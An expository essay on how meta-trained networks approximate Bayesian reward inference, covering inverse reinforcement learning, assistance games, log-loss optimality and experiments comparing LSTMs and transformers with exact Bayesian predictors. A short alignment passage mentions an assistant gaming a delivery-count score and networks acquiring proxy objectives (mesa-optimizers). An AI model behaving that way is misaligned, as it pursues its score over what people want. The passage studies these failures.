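# Meta-Trained Neural Networks as Approximate Bayes-Optimal Reward Inferrers

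## Background on reward inference and meta-training

Reward inference is the problem of working out what a person wants from what the person does. For example, a household assistant might watch someone choose drinks at a kitchen counter. On Monday and Tuesday, the person chooses coffee over tea. On Wednesday, the coffee has run out, and the person chooses cola over lemonade. On Thursday, the person is busy, and the assistant must decide whether to fetch iced tea or orange juice, the only drinks on the counter. Nobody has told the assistant what the person likes, so it must decide using the three earlier choices and some general idea of how people's choices follow from their wants.

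Copying does not settle the choice between the iced tea and the juice, because the person has never faced it. The iced tea is the better bet if caffeine was the attraction, and the juice is better if the person simply dislikes tea. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) divides methods of learning from demonstrations into those that replicate the behaviour directly (behavioural cloning) and those that try to recover the objective behind it. Recovering the objective takes more work, but the objective still gives guidance when the kitchen changes.

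### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as Ng and Russell (2000) define it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Engineers already use IRL in practice, and Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention navigation in Google Maps and self-driving vehicles in heavy traffic.

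Those applications generally settle on one reward function. Behaviour rarely singles one out, though, and even an unlimited supply of demonstrations can leave several reward functions that explain it equally well. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the candidates and attaching a probability to each. Their method, Bayesian IRL, applies Bayes' rule to rewards:

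P(θ | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | θ) P(θ)

Here θ is the reward parameters, the hidden quantities that determine what the person wants. In the kitchen example, these might be one number for how much the person values caffeine and another for how much they dislike tea. P(θ) is the prior, the probability of each θ before any evidence. P(behaviour | θ) is the probability that a person with those wants would show the observed behaviour. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total over all θ is one gives the posterior, the probability of each θ given the behaviour seen so far.

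The middle term needs a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each action for a person with given reward parameters. The standard choice is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over every action a′ available to the person in situation s. Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less. β sets how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever the person wants. At β = 1, an action worth one unit more than another is about 2.7 times as likely; at β = 3, it is about 20 times as likely. Under this model, the more reward a mistake loses, the less often people make it, so a single odd choice shifts the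 posterior without ruling out any value of θ.

Ramachandran and Amir's model assumes that the person is already trying to maximise reward and follows the same policy (the same rule from situations to actions) throughout. Someone who tries a new tea just to find out what it tastes like violates both assumptions. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists several other human models, including one in which people act rationally except for occasional lapses, and explicit models of irrationality. Bayes' rule works with any of these, but the quality of the posterior is limited by how well the chosen model describes the person's behaviour.

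Once the assistant has a posterior over rewards, it must still choose which drink to fetch. Ramachandran and Amir proved that if an assistant must fix its policy in advance, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for the reward function averaged over the posterior. On Thursday the assistant can therefore score each drink under every candidate θ, average the scores using the posterior as weights, and fetch the drink with the highest average. The result does not cover an assistant that can gather more evidence first, for instance by asking.

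### Why exact inference is expensive

The formula for the posterior is short, but the Q in it is hard to compute. Q depends on the best the person could do from each situation onwards, so a solver has to work out a separate plan for each candidate reward θ. This is trivial when the person is choosing between two drinks on a counter, but when they are cooking a meal, where an early choice of pan constrains everything after it, the solver has to plan the whole meal again for every θ.

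Except in a few special cases, nobody can write the posterior in closed form. Ramachandran and Amir approximated it with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that take a random walk through the candidates. At each step, their algorithm slightly alters the current reward function, compares the posterior probabilities of the old and new versions, and moves or stays accordingly. The comparison needs only the ratio of the two probabilities, so the rescaling constant cancels, but it still needs Q for the new candidate. The algorithm saves computation by storing the current best policy and updating it only when the new reward makes some other action better. Even so, as Bajgar and colleagues pointed out in 2024, the original approach may have to solve the planning problem thousands of times in a single inference.

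They addressed this by reversing the calculation. Computing Q from rewards requires planning, but computing rewards from Q takes roughly one step of arithmetic, which is to subtract the discounted value of the best next action from the value of the current one. Their random walk therefore moves through possible Q functions and computes the rewards from each. The 2026 method by Bajgar and colleagues keeps this reversal but replaces the random walk with variational inference, which fits a distribution of a convenient shape to the posterior. It learned from the raw pixels of two Atari games, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. Variational inference adds another layer of approximation, however, because the true posterior may not have that shape.

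### Paying for inference once

All of these methods start from scratch with each new set of demonstrations. Amortized inference instead trains a network once, and the network can then compute an approximate posterior for each new set in one pass.

Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, use a thrown ball to explain how a network can learn to infer a posterior from simulations. The unknown is the angle of the throw, the evidence is the distance the ball travels, and wind adds noise. They draw 1,000 angles from the prior, simulate a throw for each, and train a network on the resulting pairs to assign high probability to the angle that produced each distance. They never compute a posterior during training, but given a distance of 13 metres, the trained network returns a distribution with two peaks, because a low throw and a high throw can both land there. The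 same network can be used for 15 or 16 metres without new simulations or retraining.

The same method can infer goals. A goal replaces the angle, a simulated person pursuing that goal replaces the throw, and the person's actions replace the distance. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) uses a similar approach. In its setting, applying Bayes' rule to goals requires a quantity that reflects how much reward all possible courses of action would collect under each goal. This is because a demonstration is strong evidence for a goal only if it collects more reward than that baseline. The quantity is hard to estimate, so the method fits an approximate posterior over goals instead.

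An amortized network's inferences depend on the distribution of its training examples. *PriorGuide* (2025) calls this distribution the training prior, and it need not match anyone's considered beliefs about the world. If the simulated people in training all loved caffeine, the network's posterior will lean towards a love of caffeine for everyone. Deistler and colleagues also warn that a simulator can badly distort the inferences if no setting of its parameters can reproduce the real data. A model of human behavior that fits no real person has this problem.

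### Meta-training

The ball-throwing network sees all its evidence at once and reports a distribution over the hidden quantity. An assistant sees evidence arrive bit by bit, and usually nobody asks it for a distribution; it has to predict or act. Meta-training extends the idea to this setting. One network trains on many tasks drawn from a distribution, so that it adapts to a new task from its inputs alone, with its weights fixed. (Weights are the numerical connection strengths that training adjusts.)

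Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the loop in its basic form. Applied to the kitchen, it runs as follows:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting state.
2. Draw reward parameters θ from the training prior, without showing them to the network.
3. Run an episode. A simulated person with those parameters makes choices, and the network receives them one at a time and responds to each.
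4. Score the responses, add up the scores over a batch of such episodes, adjust the weights slightly to improve the total, and start again.

Because the memory starts out blank and θ stays hidden, the network cannot carry over what it learned about the last person or observe the current person's θ. The only way to score well across many people is to use the choices made so far in the episode.

Designers can score the network's responses in several ways. The network can predict the person's next choice and lose more points the less probability it gave to the choice the person actually made. It can name the best action, which is compared during training with the answer of an expert who knows the task. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) describes a transformer trained this way, which receives a record of past experience and a current situation and must output the optimal action. Or the network can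 act for itself and receive the reward that its actions earn.

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple prediction task. A biologist has measured three insects of a new species at 16, 12 and 15 cm and wants to predict the length of the fourth. Across species, mean lengths follow a normal distribution centred on 10 cm with a standard deviation of 3 cm. Within a species, individual lengths are normally distributed around the mean with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The exact Bayesian forecast, called the posterior predictive, averages the predictions for every possible species mean, weighted by the posterior. It centres on about 13.8 cm, below the three insects' average of 14.3 cm because the prior mean is only 10 cm. A meta-trained network is not given the formula for this forecast. Instead, an outer training loop adjusts its weights to improve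 its predictions of the next length in sequences from simulated species. It can be shown that the prediction with the best expected score is exactly the Bayesian one.

### Learning in the weights and adaptation in the activations

A meta-trained network learns on two timescales. During meta-training, the weights change slowly over thousands of episodes and come to encode what the tasks have in common, such as how strongly people tend to care about caffeine and how reliably they act on that preference. Within an episode, the weights can stay fixed while the activations, the temporary signals that pass through the network as it processes its inputs, change to encode what is specific to the current person.

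A network's architecture determines where it stores temporary information. A recurrent network reads its inputs one by one and keeps an internal state that it updates at each step. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, keeps the whole sequence of past inputs in its context window and accesses it directly.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, demonstrated the separation between learning in the weights and learning in the activations on a simple gambling game. They trained a recurrent network with 48 units for 20,000 episodes, each consisting of 100 pulls on two slot machines with new, unknown payout probabilities. They then fixed the weights by setting the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new episodes. The network still adapted to each new pair of machines, but when they removed the reward from its inputs, it performed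 at chance. Ordinary reinforcement learning had tuned the weights so that the network's activations carried out a second learning procedure, which could differ from the first in almost any respect.

It is harder to establish what that second procedure consists of. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang et al., 2025) notes that early networks of this type did well only on tasks similar to those in training. It reports one hypothesis, that such a network identifies the training tasks most like the new one and acts as if it were facing one of them. In the kitchen, an assistant that worked this way would match Thursday's person to a type of person it had met in the simulator. For most people, it might fetch the same drink as an assistant that weighed the evidence properly.

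### Assistance games and alignment

In IRL the machine watches a person demonstrate a task, whereas in an assistance game both act in the same environment. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define an assistance game as one between a human and an assistant who share a reward function, whose parameters θ only the human knows at the start. The human's actions depend on the current situation and θ, while the assistant's can depend only on the history of situations and actions so far. Because both receive the same reward, the assistant gains nothing by merely looking helpful, and it has a reason to find out what the person wants when a mistake would lose much of that reward. It might, for example, show the person two options and wait for a response before acting. Researchers introduced the idea earlier as "hidden-goal MDPs" in 2014 and "cooperative inverse reinforcement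 learning" in 2016. If a fixed model replaces the human, training the assistant fits the meta-training loop of drawing θ, playing an episode and scoring it by the shared reward.

Training can go wrong in the score it uses or in the behaviour it produces. AI safety researchers call the first a failure of outer alignment, meaning that the training objective doesn't capture what its designers want. For example, if the score counted drinks delivered, an assistant could score highly by bringing a person far more drinks than they wanted.

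Inner alignment concerns whether the trained network pursues the training objective. Even if the score is exactly right, the network may have acquired a proxy objective, which agrees with the score on the training tasks but can differ from it elsewhere. For example, if the favourite drink were nearest the person in every simulated kitchen, a network that aimed for the nearest drink would score perfectly in training.

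A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is a trained network that searches over actions or plans to satisfy some objective. Training selects weights by their score and does not set that objective directly, so the objective can be a proxy for the one used in training. The networks of Wang and colleagues make the idea easier to picture, but a network can run a learning procedure without searching over plans. Whether a given reward inferrer searches over plans is an empirical question.

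Any network that has learned to infer rewards raises two questions. The first is how closely its answers match those of the exact Bayesian calculation, both for people like the simulated ones and for people unlike them. The second is whether it reaches those answers by estimating what the person wants and updating that estimate according to the prior and the human model, or by following a rule that requires less computation and leads to the same action.

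## Why the best-scoring network behaves like a Bayesian reward inferrer

The prediction with the best expected score is the Bayesian one, as in the insect example. In 2019, Ortega and colleagues derived this result for sequences of observations drawn from many possible tasks. When the hidden part of each task is what a person wants, the best-scoring network therefore behaves as if it were inferring a reward.

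### From log loss to Bayes' rule

The derivation uses log loss, a standard penalty for probabilistic predictions. If the network assigned probability q to the observation that occurred, its loss is −log q. The loss is zero when q = 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero.

Let x stand for all the observations in one episode, and let q(x) be the probability the network gives to the whole sequence, which is the product of its step-by-step predictions. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalties over the episode add up to −log q(x). The simulator draws a task θ with probability P(θ) and then a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The expected loss is therefore

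L(q) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σ_x P(x | θ) [−log q(x)]

The network never sees θ, so the term in square brackets depends only on x, and the sum over θ can go first:

L(q) = −Σ_x P(x) log q(x), where P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ)

P(x) is the mixture distribution, the frequency of x across all the simulated tasks together. To find the q with the smallest loss, subtract the loss of a predictor that uses P itself:

L(q) − L(P) = Σ_x P(x) log [P(x) / q(x)]

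The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P and q. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals P, so the mixture distribution P is the unique minimiser. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) interpret this divergence as how much worse the network predicts than the best predictor that does not know the task.

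The last step goes from whole sequences to single predictions. A network that agrees with P on every sequence also agrees with it on the next observation x_t, given the earlier observations x_<t:

q(x_t | x_<t) = P(x_t | x_<t) = Σ_θ P(x_t | θ, x_<t) P(θ | x_<t)

This weighted average is the posterior predictive.

Counting simulated people shows why Bayes' rule appears without anyone programming it. In a simpler kitchen, each person prefers either tea or coffee and chooses their preferred drink 80% of the time. The training prior is 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for coffee. Of 1,000 simulated people, 300 prefer coffee, and 240 of them choose it first. The other 700 prefer tea, but 140 of them choose coffee first. So 380 people choose coffee first, and 240 of them prefer it, which gives a posterior probability of 63.2% that someone who chooses coffee first prefers it. Of the same 380 people, 220, or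 57.9%, choose coffee again (192 who prefer it and 28 who don't).

To minimise log loss after an opening coffee choice, the network only has to match that 57.9%. This is the Bayesian answer because the episodes that open with coffee already contain the two kinds of people in the proportions given by Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call such training data Bayes-filtered.

Not knowing the task adds only a limited amount to the ideal predictor's total loss. The mixture P(x) includes a term for the true task θ*, so it is at least P(θ*) P(x | θ*). Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that of one that knew θ* from the start by at most −log P(θ*), however long the episode lasts. With natural logarithms, this limit is 0.36 for someone who prefers tea and 1.20 for someone who prefers coffee, so less common preferences can add more loss.

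The network also needs some information about past choices, but not the full sequence. In this kitchen, each coffee choice multiplies the odds that the person prefers coffee by four, and each tea choice divides them by four. The number of coffee choices minus the number of tea choices is therefore a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything relevant to the posterior. A network that predicts optimally must carry at least this much information from one step to the next.

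### What the network learns depends on its target

Designers can ask a network for something other than the next observation, and the ideal output changes with the target and the penalty.

Researchers who have a simulator can train the network to report θ, as in the ball-throwing example. Under log loss, the argument above applies with θ in place of the next observation, so the optimal output is the full posterior. Under squared error, the optimal output is only the posterior mean. *Learning to Infer* (Li and Yang, 2026) shows that a network's excess squared error equals the average squared distance between its output and the posterior mean, so reducing the error brings the output closer to that mean but does not require it to capture anything else about the posterior.

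With two drinks, the mean is enough because, if coffee counts as 1 and tea as 0, it is the probability of coffee. But suppose θ is the value a person places on caffeine, and the assistant must serve either a caffeinated drink worth θ or a plain one worth zero. The mean of θ is 0 both when θ is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and when θ is certainly 0. Finding out θ before serving is worth half a point on average in the first case, because the assistant can then serve caffeine only to people who like it, and nothing in the second. If the network outputs only the mean, the assistant can't tell these cases apart.

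Designers can instead train the network to predict the person's next action. This needs no labels for θ, so they can also use recordings of real people. Under log loss, the optimal prediction is the posterior predictive distribution, which in the kitchen example gives coffee a probability of 0.579 after one coffee choice.

Accuracy, the share of correct guesses, is much less demanding. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026), a paper on transformers that learn the rules of grid patterns from examples, points out that the best guess under this score is just the most likely outcome. In the kitchen, the most accurate guess is "coffee" after either one or two coffee choices, even though the second choice makes the preference much clearer.

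A prediction of someone's next action accounts for the chance that they make a mistake. Even a predictor that knew this person preferred coffee would assign only a 0.8 probability to them choosing it. To recover the preference from the prediction, an assistant has to invert the human model. Here, (0.579 − 0.2) / 0.6 gives the posterior of 0.632. The calculation is this short because the human model has only one parameter, and its value is known.

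### Acting for a reward the assistant cannot see

The remaining option is to let the network act, without requiring it to report a belief, and to score it by the reward the person would assign. The best network then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward given what it has seen, including actions whose only benefit is information.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best assistant for a fixed human policy in an assistance game is equivalent to solving a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POMDP is a decision problem for one agent that cannot see the whole state of its environment. Here, the state consists of the visible situation s and the hidden reward parameters θ. Because the person follows a fixed policy, they are part of the environment, and their actions are observations that carry information about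 θ.

The agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief b, which here is the posterior over θ, together with the current situation. The value of the best policy satisfies

V(s, b) = max_a { Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + E[V(s′, b′)] }

R is the immediate reward for action a. The second term is the expected value of continuing from the next situation s′ with the updated belief b′. Because of this term, an action can be worth taking even if it brings no immediate reward.

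Suppose a correct delivery in the kitchen earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and asking earns −0.2 but always gets a truthful answer. Asking first and then delivering the right drink earns 0.8 in total. Delivering the more likely drink without asking has an expected reward equal to the probability that it is the right one.

| Choices seen so far | P(prefers coffee) | P(next choice is coffee) | Value of the best delivery | Value of asking | Best action |
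|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.380 | 0.700 (tea) | 0.800 | Ask |
| One coffee | 0.632 | 0.579 | 0.632 (coffee) | 0.800 | Ask |
| Two coffees | 0.873 | 0.724 | 0.873 (coffee) | 0.800 | Fetch coffee |

The comparison changes if the assistant can wait and watch one more choice without a penalty. After one coffee choice, the person picks coffee again with probability 0.579, and delivering coffee is then worth 0.873. Otherwise the person picks tea, the belief returns to the prior, and the assistant asks, which is worth 0.8. Watching is therefore worth 0.842 on average, which is more than asking immediately. To work this out, the assistant has to consider what it will believe later as well as what it believes now.

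In larger problems, such calculations quickly become impractical. Even when the hidden reward is a single fixed goal and every action has a predictable effect, deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected score is PSPACE-complete. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows an efficient general method for such problems.

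Meta-training can approximate the optimal policy, but this is harder than training a predictor because the optimal policy is unknown, so there are no correct actions to train the network on. In the method Ortega and colleagues described in 2019, the network starts by acting almost at random while estimating the total future reward of each action, and the training loop gradually makes it favour the actions with higher estimates. If the network commits to an action too early, it may never learn the value of asking.

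The equivalence with a POMDP also depends on the person following a fixed rule. In the full assistance game, the person can adapt too. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) notes that teaching by the person and learning by the assistant both emerge from optimal play in that game, without being explicit objectives. An assistant trained with a fixed simulated person can learn to interpret the person's teaching only if the designers build teaching into the simulation.

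### Conditions and gaps in the theorem

These results describe the minimum of the expected loss, which a real network may not reach. The network has to be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian answer, and a recurrent network therefore also needs enough memory for the sufficient statistic. Training also has to converge fully, which Ortega and colleagues call "a very strong assumption". *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) introduces the term "Bayes gap" for the distance between a trained model and the Bayes-optimal predictor.

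The number of training tasks also matters, because training averages over a finite sample of simulated people. If a generic network takes a whole dataset as one long input, existing guarantees can require the number of weights and training tasks to grow exponentially with the number of observations. Li and Yang avoid this with a network that processes every observation in the same way and averages the results. For statistical models with a fixed number of parameters, the required numbers of weights and tasks then grow only polynomially. This approach relies on the order of the observations not mattering, as in the tea-and-coffee kitchen, so it would not suit a person whose tastes drift.

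A network with a small expected loss can still predict badly after unusual histories, because the KL divergence weights each sequence by how often it occurs in training. Five coffee choices followed by five tea choices turn up in about one in 10,000 simulated episodes of ten choices, so getting the next prediction badly wrong barely raises the expected loss. A real person who has just given up coffee might produce that sequence.

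Some histories never occur in training. If the simulated people always chose their preferred drink, a coffee choice followed by a tea choice would have probability zero, and the loss would not constrain the network's response. Bayes' rule would also be undefined, since it would divide zero by zero. The theorem also doesn't cover episodes longer than those in training. In both cases, the network's behaviour depends on how it happens to generalise. Even a network that matches the exact calculation inherits any error in the model of human behaviour.

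Language models are a less controlled case, because nobody knows the distribution of tasks implicit in their training text. Genewein and colleagues argue that models should approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but that a given model may fall short because of limited data, imperfect optimisation or unfamiliar inputs. Their argument holds on average over the training distribution, since any reduction in expected log loss reduces the KL divergence by the same amount, but it doesn't guarantee improvement on every history.

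The theorem also concerns only the network's inputs and outputs, so it does not require any part of the network to represent what the person wants. In an episode of ten drink choices, 1,023 different histories can precede a choice. A network could store a separate prediction for each history and get the best possible score. It could get the same score by keeping a running count of coffee's lead over tea, which takes only 19 values. Ortega and colleagues note that the training loss does not favour the smallest memory, and that training runs from different random starting points can produce different internal states.

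A matching prediction also doesn't reveal the belief behind it. A network that predicts coffee with probability 0.579 may be weighing two kinds of people, or it may treat everyone as someone who picks coffee 57.9% of the time. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish such cases using only the network's outputs. The method has the network generate many long continuations of the same history, then computes the hidden quantity from each. In the kitchen example, a network with the right belief would produce continuations that settle near 80% coffee about 63% of the time and near 20% coffee otherwise. A network that treats everyone alike would settle near 58% every time. The method recovers the belief implied by the network's predictions, but it could not distinguish the stored table from the running count.

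### When a network treats its own guesses as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed that a network trained to imitate an expert can fail even when it predicts the expert's actions perfectly. Designers might choose imitation because training by reward is difficult and demonstrations seem easier to use. They would record an expert who already knows what each person wants, train a network to predict the expert's next action, and let the network act by sampling from its predictions.

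The paper's smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and the other with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, so someone watching the expert open box 1 can correctly conclude that the prize is there. Now the network takes over with no information about where the prize is, and it opens each box with probability one half. If it then updates as though the expert had made the choice, it assigns probability one to the prize being in whichever box it opened, even though it chose at random.

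The kitchen example is less extreme. Suppose the recordings show a housekeeper who knows each person's preference and fetches the preferred drink 80% of the time. After the person has chosen coffee once, the network assigns a probability of 0.632 to their preferring coffee, and it happens to fetch coffee. If it treats its own delivery as the housekeeper's, the probability rises to 0.873, just as if the person had chosen coffee a second time. An assistant relying on that figure would stop asking, even though it had learned nothing new about the person.

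Ortega and colleagues trace this self-delusion to a single factor in Bayes' rule. For an action a and an outcome o, the two possible updates are

a treated as the expert's action: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

a treated as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

In the mathematics of causation, the notation do(a) means that something outside the usual chain of causes set the action. An expert's action is evidence about θ because the expert chose it based on θ. The network chose its action without access to θ, so the factor P(a | θ) must be left out, but the action's outcome still counts as evidence.

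They illustrated the difference with a five-armed gambling game. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator that counted its own pulls as the expert's settled mostly on a wrong arm in two of three simulated 20-round runs, pulling the same wrong arm 19 times in one of them. When the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more and ended up favouring the best arm in all three runs.

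The deluded imitator gets stuck because it counts each pull as stronger evidence for an arm than a failure is against it. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm when it is the best, so each pull multiplies the odds that the arm is best, relative to any one other arm, by six. A failure to pay out divides those odds by three, so pulling an arm and winning nothing still doubles them. If the imitator treated the pull as an intervention, the same failure would cut the odds to a third of their previous value.

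Language models face a version of this problem, since people write with knowledge and intentions that do not appear on the page. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a model trained on the trades of an expert who has private information. The expert profits from every trade in the data, so a model that imitates the expert predicts a profit from any trade it makes. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses there are cheeseburgers on the menu and keeps returning to that guess after the customer corrects it. They expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, for instance when a user plainly states a preference.

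The remedy in training is counterfactual teaching. At each step, the network predicts the expert's action and then samples its own action, from which the episode continues. The expert reveals what they would have done at that point, and the network is trained with log loss on its prediction. Because the network's own actions were sampled without knowledge of θ, they carry no hidden information about θ during training, so the network learns to treat them as interventions.

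Recordings alone cannot provide this teaching. If the network fetches tea where the recorded housekeeper fetched coffee, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with tea may come from a person with different preferences. More recordings don't help, because the hidden preference shaped the actions in all of them. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues regarded learning an adaptive policy from recordings alone as an open problem. A simulator avoids this problem because it has access to θ and can compute the expert's answer in any situation the network reaches. An assistant trained directly on the hidden reward also avoids it, because it took all the actions in its training episodes itself.

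Even without the delusion, an imitator falls short of the best policy. A perfectly trained imitator picks each action with the probability that the expert would pick it, averaged over the posterior. If the expert always fetches the right drink, then after one coffee choice the imitator fetches coffee 63.2% of the time and tea otherwise, which makes it right 53.5% of the time. It never asks which drink the person wants, because the expert already knows and has no reason to ask. In the same position, an assistant trained on the reward would ask and earn a reward of 0.8.

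## Trained networks compared with exact Bayesian solutions

The optimality proof assumes a network has reached the minimum of its training loss. To find out how close real networks get, researchers train them on problems small enough that a short program can compute the exact Bayesian answer at every step. The hidden quantity in these problems is a coin's bias, a slot machine's payout rate or a line's slope, rather than a person's preferences. The calculation is the same as in the kitchen example, where the hidden quantity is a taste for coffee.

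### Matching predictions and rewards

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran the first direct test in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, using 14 tasks. In ten of them, the network predicts the next observation, which might be a coin flip, a roll of a loaded three-sided die, or a number from a bell curve with an unknown centre. In the other four, it plays a two-armed bandit, where at each step it pulls one of two levers with unknown payout rates and receives its payout. Each episode lasts 20 steps, and the simulator draws new hidden quantities for each one.

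If every coin bias is equally likely at the start, the Bayesian probability that the next flip is heads, after h heads and t tails, is (h + 1) / (h + t + 2). After three heads and one tail, this is 0.667. For the bandits, the exact Bayesian player computes a score for each lever from its past payouts. This score, the Gittins index, reflects both the lever's expected payout and the value of learning more about it. The player then pulls the lever with the higher score.

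The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), recurrent networks whose trained gates control how much of the old memory is kept at each step. The team trained the prediction networks on log loss for 10 million steps and the bandit networks on their payouts for 100 million. For each task, the team trained ten networks from different random starting weights.

To compare predictions, the team gave the network and the exact predictor the same observations, measured the KL divergence between their forecasts at each of the 20 steps, and added up the results. Bandits needed a different measure because several strategies can be equally good. When two levers look identical at the start, for example, it makes no difference which one a player pulls first. The team therefore compared the total reward each player earned, so that differences in behaviour counted only if they affected reward.

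By both measures, the trained networks were "virtually indistinguishable" from the exact solutions. The ten runs behaved differently early in training and then converged on the same behaviour. The networks also stayed close to the exact solutions over 30 steps, although their training episodes lasted only 20. Memory was essential, since performance fell sharply when the team replaced the LSTM with a network that received only the last few steps as input.

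### Comparing internal states

Matching outputs don't show whether a network keeps a running count or something more like a stored table. Mikulik and colleagues therefore compared the internal states of an LSTM and the exact coin predictor using simulation, an idea from theoretical computer science. Both are machines whose state changes with each input and determines the next output. The exact predictor's state is a pair of counts, while the LSTM's is a list of 64 numbers. One machine simulates another if a fixed translation turns the second machine's states into states of the first, so that the states still correspond after every input and the outputs are the same.

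Nobody can check every possible input sequence, so the team used an approximate version:

1. Run both agents on the same 500 episodes and record their states.
2. Reduce the LSTM's state to its main directions of variation, keeping as many numbers as the Bayesian agent's state has (between two and four).
3. Train a separate small network to translate one agent's states into the other's.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the state error, which is how far the translated states lie from the real ones. Then let the receiving agent produce an output from each translated state, and measure how far that output is from the original agent's.

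Translating from the LSTM to the Bayesian agent produced almost no error of either kind, so in this sense the Bayesian agent simulates the network. Translating in the other direction often produced an output error too large to ignore.

The team's explanation is that the LSTM stores more information than it needs. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads contain the same counts, so they leave the Bayesian agent in the same state, but they may leave the LSTM in two different states because its memory still reflects the order of the flips. A translation from the Bayesian agent to the LSTM would then have to map one state to two, which is impossible. The LSTM's memory is a sufficient statistic but not a minimal one, and the training loss doesn't penalise the extra information. The procedure may also have added some error, because when the team translated a Bayesian state into an LSTM state, they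 could set only the few main directions and filled in the 60 or more remaining ones with average values.

In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had a low state error, often no higher than after training. Mikulik and colleagues suspect a "reservoir effect", in which a large recurrent network with random weights sends almost every history to a different memory state. A flexible translator could then recover the payout counts from that state. A low state error therefore shows that the memory contains the relevant information, but not that the network uses it. The output error is more informative, because an untrained network's outputs do not resemble the Bayesian agent's.

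### The reviewers' objections

In a published NeurIPS review of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), one reviewer found the result unsurprising, because enough training should produce the optimal policy if the network can represent it and the training feedback favours it. The same reviewer called the amount of training "eye-watering" for such simple functions, and saw success on a two-armed bandit after 100 million trials as no evidence that the method would work on complex tasks. In chess or Go, for instance, the best move is hard to work out from the position, which is why programs for those games search ahead.

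Another reviewer asked why these networks wouldn't be expected to be Bayes-optimal on such simple problems, and wanted experiments that could distinguish the Bayesian explanation from others. This reviewer also interpreted the failed reverse translation less charitably, suggesting that the extra information in the LSTM's memory might reflect accidental patterns in the training data. If so, the LSTM could stop matching the Bayesian agent on a new distribution of tasks. The paper had tested new episodes only from the training distribution.

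A third reviewer pointed out that the translator was itself an expressive neural network, which made it hard to tell whether the structure it found belonged to the LSTM or to the translator. The low state error of untrained networks supports this objection. The reviewer asked for a comparison with an agent of limited memory, and the published paper includes one. Three of the four reviewers raised their scores after the authors replied.

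### Networks that depart from their training prior

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how transformers handle new tasks by varying the number of different tasks they saw in training. Each task was a hidden list w of eight numbers. The transformer received up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight inputs x and an output y, which was w·x (each input multiplied by the matching number in w, then summed) plus random noise. It had to predict the output for each new x from the examples before it. For instance, w could be how much a person values caffeine, sugar and six other properties, x a description of a drink by those properties, and y the person's rating of it.

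Before training, the team drew M such lists from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and every training episode used one of them. They compared the network with two exact Bayesian predictors. The memorising predictor takes the M training tasks as its prior and estimates w as a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, where p_i ∝ exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²)

The sum over j covers the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. A training task that fits the examples badly gets almost no weight. Because the M tasks are the training prior, this predictor has the lowest possible training loss.

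The generalising predictor takes the whole Gaussian distribution as its prior. Its estimate is a standard formula called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X and y contain the inputs and outputs so far, and I is the identity matrix. This predictor can produce a w that never occurred in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. Similarly, an assistant trained on only 64 simulated people would treat every new person as a blend of those 64. With more tasks, the transformer's predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression. It then predicted new tasks far better than the memorising predictor did, but scored somewhat worse on the training tasks.

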